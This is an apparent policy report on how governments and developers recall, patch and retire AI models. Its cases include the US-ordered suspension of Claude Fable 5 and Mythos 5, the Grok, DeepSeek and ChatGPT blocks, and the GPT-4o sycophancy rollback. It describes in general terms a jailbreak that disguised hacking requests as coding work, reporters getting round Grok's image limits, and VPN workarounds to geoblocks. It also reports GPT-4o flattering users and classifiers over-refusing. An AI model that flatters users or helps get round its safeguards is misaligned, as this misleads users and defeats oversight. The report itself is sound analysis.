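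The Huawei licence is a better precedent for model updates than the Kaspersky ban, because it shows that a government can cut off a company and still let patches through. But the licence's ban on enhancements would be hard to apply to AI. A new safeguard classifier should qualify, because it adds no ability to the model. Retrained weights are harder to judge, because training that closes a jailbreak may also make the model better at coding, and there is no accepted test for whether a model has been enhanced. The exemption for services favours hosted models, since a developer that patches its own server sends the customer no file. Corrected weights that a developer publishes for everyone could reach a blacklisted company much as open-source Android reached Huawei.

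### The 2025 rule on weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the first US export control specifically on model weights, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule took effect on 13 January, and GAO, Congress's auditor, gives 15 May as the main compliance date. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models anywhere in the world, with an exception for companies based in eighteen friendly destinations such as Germany and Japan. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (Faegre Drinker, *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*, 2025). A corrected version of a closed model above that threshold would have needed an export licence, just as the original did.

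The rule excluded open-weight models, which the Bureau of Industry and Security described as its general practice. The rule also added no new limits on using a model over the internet. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) lists two further exclusions. One covered closed models built on published weights, as long as the extra training stayed below 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. The other covered any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The bureau believed that no existing model met the rule's threshold.

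Excluding published weights from export controls also helps safety, because the developer of an open-weight model can post a correction worldwide without a licence. A developer that keeps its weights closed may need one to send a new file to a customer's machine abroad.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the official in charge told staff not to enforce it. Commerce did not complete the rescission. It sent a final rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still formally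 in place in mid-2026. According to Pillsbury, GAO has decided that the instruction not to enforce the rule is itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. Commerce has not sent that instruction to Congress, as the act requires.

So the rule remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, but nobody enforces it. Commerce instead controls weights through "is informed" letters to individual companies and through older rules such as the Entity List, which would presumably cover any weights the developer hasn't published. Just Security notes that no export restriction applied to access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until the order of June 2026. A developer that sends patches abroad today probably needs no licence for most customers, but one letter could change that immediately.

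### Activation: who has to approve a changed model

China requires providers of public AI services that can influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In practice the first filing works much like a licence, because officials test the model before they accept it. But after a change, a provider has ten working days to update the details it filed, so it can release a fix before reporting it. A Chinese technical standard also calls for providers to repeat their own safety assessment after a major update, but doesn't define "major." A stricter filter seems unlikely to qualify, while a replacement model very likely would.

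The EU's AI Act requires no approval for changes to a general-purpose model. For high-risk systems, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. In most high-risk fields, including hiring, the provider does the assessment itself, so the delay depends on how quickly it works. For medical devices, an outside body usually has to take part. A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, which could deter a cautious hospital from adding its own filter while it waits for the developer's.

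For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act doesn't treat a change as substantial if the provider described it in its original assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea further for medical devices. Normally a manufacturer must get a new clearance, which can take months, for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 Congress has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new clearance.

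Such a plan would suit many model patches. A developer can predict that it will need to retrain a classifier, even if it can't predict the next jailbreak, and it can commit in advance to a test that the new version must pass. A fix that requires a kind of change the plan doesn't cover would still go through the ordinary review.

The US national security agencies have the strictest policy on vendors' changes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "disable or degrade, or materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI system that personnel need for their missions. The agencies are to do this through contracts or other means. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against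 the policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year.

The policy is sensibly meant to prevent a vendor in a dispute with the government, or a hacker who broke into the vendor, from switching off a system during a military operation. But the text leaves a developer unsure whether it may deploy a fix. It doesn't define "materially." It concerns what a vendor is able to do, so a vendor might have to give up automatic updates altogether, even if it promised never to misuse them. It's also unclear whether the words about approval apply to disabling a system or only to modifying one. A vendor could shut down a dangerous model with permission if they cover disabling, but must not have the means to do so at all if they cover only modifying.

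The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) supports the milder reading because it applies "prior approval" to disabling, degrading and modifying alike. But it omits the word "materially," so its wording would cover even trivial patches. The memorandum should prevail over a summary of it. The memorandum sets no deadline for the government to answer a vendor's request and has no emergency procedure for urgent fixes. Agencies may have filled these gaps in contracts or in the classified annex.

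Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, points out that a week after the memorandum, the US government made Anthropic do to allied governments what no vendor may do to the United States. Those allies now have a reason to put similar clauses in their own contracts. If they do, a developer could need approval from each government before patching a model they all use.

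### One fix on four kinds of copy

Suppose a US developer learns on a Monday that a certain wording gets its closed model to explain how to make a nerve agent. By Wednesday it has retrained its safeguard classifier to block the request. The model runs in a US cloud, on the machines of a German company that uses it to screen job applicants, on a Chinese partner's servers, and on an air-gapped US defence network.

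| Copy | Diagnosis | Delivery | Activation | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud | No localization law; the cloud company's contract decides who sees the logs | No licence, unless a Commerce letter covers the model | No approval | Whether foreign engineers could install the fix under such a letter |
| German company | GDPR limits on transfers | No licence in practice | "Substantial modification" test, once the high-risk duties apply | Whether a stricter filter can be substantial |
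| Chinese partner | Limits on exporting personal data | Licence if the partner is on the Entity List | New self-assessment if the update is major; updated filing if filed details change | What counts as major |
| Defence network | The government decides what the developer may see | The government decides when the file may enter | Approval under NSPM-11, through the contract | What "materially modify" and "degrade" mean |

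The cloud copy could have the new classifier by Wednesday night, but the German company still has to install the file. The law in Germany should cause little delay, because a filter against nerve-agent recipes doesn't change what a hiring tool is for. If the filter also rejected chemists' applications, it could affect the accuracy that the Act requires, and the provider would have to consider a new assessment.

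In China the outcome depends mostly on whether the partner is on the Entity List. An unlisted company could probably receive the classifier this week and update any filing afterwards. For a listed company, the developer would need a licence and should expect a refusal. A permission to disclose flaws still exists, but only for Huawei and its affiliates, so the developer would need legal advice even before describing the jailbreak in technical detail.

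The defence network is the hardest case because the patch might interfere with legitimate work. Military chemists may need to ask about nerve agents to defend against them, and a classifier that refuses such questions makes the system less useful to the chemists. Officials could reasonably reject the patch or ask for a version that exempts certain users. The old classifier stays in place in the meantime, which may be acceptable on a closed network where every user has a security clearance but would be much more dangerous on a public service.

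## Government-forced suspensions, worldwide and by country

So far only one government order has led a company to shut down a leading AI model worldwide. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer to comply with a US export-control directive, and it restored them 19 days later with a patch. Other governments have acted only within their own borders, against the chatbots Grok, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. These cases can show what is possible, but not how often it would happen.

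### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer, went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the Fable 5 release several times beforehand and that officials hadn't objected.

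The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor that also sells the company's models through AWS, found a jailbreak. In general terms, they made a task that the safeguards should block look like ordinary programming work. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the events of 11 and 12 June from unnamed sources on both sides. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain, according to an Anthropic source.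 Anthropic did not take them down.

Anthropic received the written order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 pm. GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout its Copilot coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026), and AWS suspended it on Bedrock. Older Claude models such as Opus 4.8 kept working, so most customers had a fallback.

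That is about as fast as a recall can go, and it was possible because both models ran only on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. The recall must therefore have reached nearly every copy by midnight.

### Why a rule on nationality shut out everyone

The order did not tell Anthropic to switch anything off. It barred only foreign nationals, though these included some of Anthropic's own employees.

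Anthropic suspended the models for all users, explaining that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company already prohibited use from China and could presumably have refused every connection from outside the United States, but geoblocking would not have satisfied the order because it cannot distinguish a French engineer working in Chicago from an American colleague in the same office.

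Asking people for their passports would have helped only with those who log in themselves. Many requests come from software. A company may build a model into its sales platform or coding tools, and all its employees' requests then arrive through one company account. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to trace every tool that might call the restricted models, including any that automatically switch to the newest version, and to work out which foreign staff could reach them. A large company might need weeks for that. Anthropic also had good reason not to guess users' nationalities, because the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal charges, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

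The government wanted a jailbreak fixed, but its order also stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the model they would have to test. The Commerce Department exempted them two weeks later.

Commerce could have written a narrower order. It cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyses its legal basis and questions whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export. A legal-technology company argued that it does not in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, perhaps before any judge had to decide.

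An order limited to adversary countries would have spared nearly every customer but changed very little, because Anthropic was already trying to keep users in those countries out. If officials feared that Chinese hackers would reach the model through a VPN (which routes a user's traffic through another country) or through a foreign company with an account, they needed a broader restriction. A list of approved customers would have been easier to apply than a test of nationality, and Commerce later used one.

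### The argument over the danger

The government has explained its reasons mostly through officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account on X the day after the shutdown. According to his account, as reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration had issued the order reluctantly and hoped Fable 5 would be back soon. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it.

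Officials were also worried about this model in particular. One told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none had passed the bar set by Mythos, the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises. The reasoning seems to be that a jailbreak is more serious in a stronger model, even if the first person to use it gets something trivial, because the next person may get more. That is a fair argument for urgency, but it would apply to any jailbreak of a very capable model, and Anthropic expects people to keep finding those.

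Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it. Gizmodo, relaying The Washington Post, traced the concern to several weeks earlier, when Anthropic showed officials a list of 111 organisations it planned to add to Project Glasswing, then apparently disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration believed had ties to China. If this access was the main concern, a patch to Fable 5 would not have addressed it, because Glasswing partners use the version with fewer safeguards.

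Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026), but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to. The evaluation is hard to judge because outsiders haven't seen it, but the order came roughly a day after Amazon's call, which suggests that the evaluation was brief.

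Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the standard. Its statement called the jailbreak narrow, meaning it unlocked one specific behaviour. Before release, Anthropic, the US government, the UK institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company suspects that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak. If finding one justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people," it argued, developers could hardly release any new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

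Anthropic later tested its claim that the jailbreak revealed nothing special. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All the models it tried could also reproduce the single exploit, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If it is right, the recall reached nearly every copy of Fable 5 but prevented almost none of the misuse that this technique allowed, because an attacker could do the same work with another model right away.

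Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. The company had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than Amazon's findings warranted. In a longer analysis, summarised in *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026), she wrote that Amazon's researchers had needed manual work to turn the model's answers into usable scripts. The technique also did not unlock the ability that made Mythos notable, which was autonomously finding several vulnerabilities and combining them into an attack. Moussouris also argued that the flaw "cannot meaningfully be fixed," because defenders have to make the same requests when they repair their own software.

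Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Fable 5's protections had been so aggressive that people in their field joked about them on launch day. The signatories know the subject, but many of them also use such models at work and had just lost the best one. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer. Her assessment may be right, but one by someone neither side had picked would have carried more weight.

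*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) also reports criticism of Anthropic from the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic had presented the first Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. A voluntary pause on the Friday afternoon, while engineers trained a better classifier, would probably have harmed the company much less than the order did. But by Anthropic's account, officials had given it an hour and a half and no details.

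Allied governments had no part in this argument, though their citizens also lost access. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it was shut off. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI critical infrastructure and said that if someone else controls it, they can shut it off. Tom's Hardware, citing Euronews, reported similar reactions in Canada and the Netherlands. Allies in this position have a good reason to prefer models whose weights they can keep on their own machines. If enough governments and companies choose such models, the next recall will reach fewer copies.

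### The patch and its price

Anthropic's patch was a new safeguard classifier, trained to recognise and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the technique gets through, the answer may contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

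The figure covers one technique, and Anthropic does not give the number of attempts behind it. A determined attacker can also try more than once. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The real odds should be much lower, because Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days partly to detect this kind of persistence, and it can close the account. Someone who rewords the trick is a bigger problem, since the classifier may not recognise the new version.

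CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the patch. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong." This is good evidence that the new safeguards work reasonably well, though it was reported by the company being tested. It also makes the order harder to explain. If CAISI's researchers already considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, they can't have thought the model was unsafe until the new classifier was added. Either other officials had a stricter standard, or they wanted something from Anthropic besides the patch.

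The new classifier raises more false alarms. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only those requests. Fable 5 already had a much larger margin than earlier models, and Anthropic says that Amazon's technique got no further than the margin. The new classifier blocks that technique, but it also blocks more ordinary coding and debugging, which makes the model less useful to defenders. Moussouris had predicted roughly this when she wrote that any attempted fix would weaken the model for defence.

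Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests it now blocks, so outsiders can't weigh those refusals against the benefit. *Fable's Return and Fallout* offers only anecdotes: some users complained within days that coding had become more restricted and that the model refused basic biology questions. The biology refusals probably had another cause, since the new classifier was aimed at cybersecurity and Fable 5 had launched with separate restrictions on biological research.

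When the classifier blocks a request, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so the user may well get the same help unless that model's own safeguards intervene. The patch makes sense as a way to keep people from Fable 5's stronger abilities, but it seems to do little to keep them from the specific results in Amazon's report.

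### The return, in stages

Commerce first relaxed the controls on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5. Its letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to supply the model without a licence to organisations on an attached list, and allowed their foreign employees to use it. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

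The version with fewer safeguards came back first because Commerce could control who had it. The list also solved the problem that had forced the general shutdown. Anthropic knows which organisations hold accounts, and the new terms no longer required it to know the nationality of each person who worked there.

Commerce withdrew the June controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which refers to the bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that the wrong users would get them.

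Partner clouds had all stopped serving the model on the same evening, but each had to restore its own service, so they took a little longer and came back unevenly. On the afternoon of 1 July, Japan time, an engineer at the Japanese cloud company Classmethod tried Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that a request through the US route worked, but the worldwide route returned errors and a third way of reaching the model failed in all five regions tested. GitHub announced the model's return to Copilot the same day, in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces. Google Cloud was still telling developers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon" when it announced another Claude model.

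Some websites give a different history. Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Regulation News Today* dates the return to about 18 June and describes new identity checks and blocks by nationality. Anthropic's account contradicts this, as does Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Anthropic's notice to its own models, which Willison (2026) published in August, repeats the dates of 12 June, 30 June and 1 July. A company that believed the website's version might have spent days preparing for nationality checks that did not exist.

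Along with the patch, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity. Because the patch and the promises came together, outsiders cannot tell which of them persuaded Commerce, or how many of the 19 days went into engineering. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. His statement makes the process sound less voluntary, and may lead the next developer to give in at the government's first request.

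### Grok: blocking a feature where it is illegal

Other governments have had to rely on users' location, which is easier to check than nationality but also easier to fake. The clearest recent example involves Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly.

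Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. Malaysia's communications regulator had sent X and xAI two notices and found their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report harmful images. Both countries had internet providers stop connecting users to Grok. This doesn't require the developer's cooperation, but it blocks harmless uses along with abusive ones and covers only the addresses the providers know about. The Guardian reported that Grok's account on X kept answering people in Malaysia, and that users could reach the blocked site with a VPN or by changing a network setting.

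xAI then introduced a narrower measure. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for anyone. It also said it would geoblock the creation of such images in places where they are illegal. On paper this is a better fit for the fault than a national ban, because it removes one ability and leaves the rest of the chatbot alone. But it makes the company the judge of what each country's law forbids, and the announcement named no countries.

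Within days, reporters at The Guardian found gaps. They used the separate Grok web app to turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them undressing, and posted the results on X. Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then tried the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another, often saying that the person in the picture had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and for 29 of 43 at the end of the month. Meanwhile, Grok's public account was producing far fewer such images than before.

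The reporters' success rate fell from 82% to 67%, but two small batches aren't enough to tell whether xAI had improved anything. They also don't isolate the effect of the geoblock, because the reporters were testing whether Grok would make the images at all, and xAI may not have counted either country as one where creating them was illegal. (Britain's offence of creating such images came into force only in February.) The tests do show that xAI fixed the most visible channel first, while the same model could still make the images through other channels, so anyone checking a patch should try every product that uses the model.

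Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards. Both kept the option of blocking Grok again. The two governments got a faster response than regulators who opened formal investigations, but xAI was also under pressure from Britain, the EU and California at the time, so the blocks may not have been the reason.

### DeepSeek: an app without its model

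In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek's free chatbot suddenly became popular worldwide. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data the app collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

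South Korea reached a similar result by agreement. Its privacy regulator recommended a pause, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads from 15 February. The website and existing installations of the app still worked, but the regulator advised users not to enter personal information. It later found that DeepSeek had, without users' consent, sent their prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, revised its privacy policy, and returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April.

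Removing an app from a store withdraws it from new users but does not recall it from existing ones. Apple and Google can do this in minutes, one country at a time, with or without the developer's consent. It would be a weak remedy for a fault in the model, because the people most likely to have encountered the fault already have the app.

The weights of R1, the model behind the app, remained available for download throughout. DeepSeek had published them on 20 January under a licence that lets anyone run and modify them. Microsoft and AWS were offering R1 on their own clouds by the end of the month, so someone in Italy who lost the app could use the same model through an American company the next day.

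The continued availability of R1 for download didn't undermine the regulators' purpose. Their complaint concerned data that went to DeepSeek's servers in China. A person who runs R1 on a home computer sends DeepSeek nothing, so the downloadable copy was if anything the safer choice. If the regulators had objected to something R1 could do, such as help with a weapon, the two orders would have been nearly useless. Neither authority tried to have the weights taken down, so the DeepSeek cases provide no evidence on whether a takedown would have worked.

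### ChatGPT in Italy, and what users did next

Italy had used the same power two years earlier. On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a leak on 20 March that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for Italian users within about a day. It restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check, and a form that let people object to the use of their data in training. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also used OpenAI's technology, remained available in Italy.

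Italy's ban is the only one of these cases in which researchers have measured the effects of a block against a comparison group. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They compared the change in Italy after the ban with the change elsewhere over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes influences that affect all the countries alike, such as weekends. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.

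To explain the recovery, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at how people in Italy tried to get around the block. They compared Italy with a "synthetic" Italy, a weighted average of other countries that had matched Italy's earlier figures. Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose significantly after the ban. They concluded that users quickly found ways around the restriction, and that searching for them caused much of the disruption.

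The finding on circumvention is plausible, but the study has no direct observations of anyone using ChatGPT through a VPN. The searches show interest in the tools, and output could also have recovered because programmers went back to their old way of working. The finding matters for any geoblock, because programmers seem to have taken about two days to get around this one for the sake of convenience, and people who want help with a crime have a stronger motive and probably more practice at hiding their location.

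The productivity finding is less certain, because a later paper by the same authors reached a different result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. A block may have made some users much less productive without harming others. It would be unwise to use the 50% figure to estimate the productivity lost when a model is withdrawn, especially in 2026, when programmers delegate far larger tasks to models than they did in 2023.

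### Comparing the cases

| Case | Trigger | Legal lever | Scope | Time to act | Time to restore | What stayed reachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak reported by Amazon | US export-control letter | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | Under 5 hours from the letter | 19 days for Fable 5; 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | Older Claude models and rivals' models |
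| Grok in Indonesia, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | Block by internet providers | Users in Indonesia | About two weeks after the images began to spread | 22 days | Grok through a VPN |
| Grok in Malaysia, January 2026 | The same | Block by internet providers | Users in Malaysia | 8 days from the regulator's first notice | 12 days | Grok's account on X; Grok through a VPN |
| DeepSeek in Italy, January 2025 | Handling of personal data | Data protection order | People in Italy | 2 days from the first questions | The order set no end date | Published weights; R1 on other companies' clouds |
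| DeepSeek in South Korea, February 2025 | Handling of personal data | Regulator's recommendation | New downloads | About two weeks from the first questions | 72 days | Installed apps, the website, published weights |
| ChatGPT in Italy, March 2023 | Data protection breaches | Data protection order | Users in Italy | About a day from the order | 28 days | Bing's chatbot; ChatGPT through a VPN |

The times in the fifth column can't be used to rank the countries by speed because they start from different events; not every authority began with an order. The restoration times are easier to compare, but they mostly reflect how long two parties took to agree, so DeepSeek's 72 days in South Korea isn't evidence that a privacy policy is harder to fix than a jailbreak.

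The Fable 5 shutdown shows that a developer can cut off hundreds of millions of people in an evening, and that partner clouds can act as quickly. Other developers might not do the same. Anthropic is an American company that had a public share offering to protect, and it chose to obey an order it considered unjustified. DeepSeek, by contrast, told the Italian regulator that the law did not apply to it.

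These cases are also not a representative sample of what happens when a government finds a fault. They became public because the two sides disagreed or because the product was famous. If an official contacts a developer about a jailbreak and engineers fix it within days, there may be no order and no news report. Such cases could be common, and including them would make government intervention look much quicker and less disruptive than it does here.

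The biggest gap in the record is the lack of any measure of harm. Nobody has published counts of cyberattacks before and after Fable 5 went offline, or a comparison of the abusive images made in Malaysia while it blocked Grok with those made in a similar country. Grok would be the best case to study first, because its public account posted images where anyone could count them, and neighbouring countries blocked it on different dates or not at all.

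## Rollbacks and retirements that developers chose themselves

A developer can remove a bad update from its own servers in about two days, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. Retiring a model permanently takes much longer because users protest, cloud partners set their own retirement dates, and copies on customers' machines remain until the customers replace them.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback for two days and by Sunday were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday they started restoring the previous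 version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day.

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault and two to remove it. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the new system prompt was containment and the rollback was remediation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* credits outside evaluators with finding the fault, but OpenAI's account mentions only its own monitoring and its users' feedback.

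The fault came from reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and several other changes, which had each looked good alone, together weakened the main score that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before launch missed the problem because none of them measured sycophancy. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user ratings and launched. More testing of the same kind would probably not have helped, since people who enjoy flattery will rate it highly. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a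 launch even when its metrics are good.

A rollback also requires an earlier version without the fault, so it can't fix a jailbreak that works on every version. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It didn't say which versions were responsible, so the April rollback may have removed only the worst of a tendency that the model already had.

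Two smaller cases in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* suggest that the time to a fix depends mostly on detection. Monitoring detects prohibited answers much more easily than hasty ones. In June 2025, the company reversed an update to o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content. On 10 January 2026, it accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's reasoning time on the "Extended" setting, and it did not restore the old value until 4 February, 25 days later.

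### How GPT-4o came back, and when it ended

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Old conversations opened in the new model. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison noted that there was no transition period and quoted a user who relied on the old model for creative work and "emotional nuance." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reversed the decision the next day. By 12 August, every paying user had GPT-4o back, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

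On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models had become warmer and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. That assumption looks low because ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users the summer before, so the true number may be several times higher. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April in chatbots they had configured themselves, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

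Neither date applied to companies whose software uses GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets one program send requests to another. Two versions from 2024 still run there, and OpenAI plans to shut them down on 14 January 2027. People who miss GPT-4o can therefore still look for another company's app that uses it, as Willison predicted some would. This does little harm in a routine retirement, but if OpenAI had removed the model from ChatGPT because it was dangerous, continued API access would have left a large gap in the recall.

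### Notice periods and fixed versions

Companies that build on a model usually choose a fixed version, often with a date in its name, so that the model their software uses doesn't change. Engineers call this pinning. The provider's retirement policy determines how long a customer can keep using a pinned version.

| Provider | Minimum notice | Exception for safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for some previews | Shorter if safety or compliance requires it |
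| Anthropic | 60 days | None on its deprecation page |
| Microsoft | 60 days; 30 for previews | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |
| AWS, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | OpenAI's exceptions apply to GPT-6.1 Sol |

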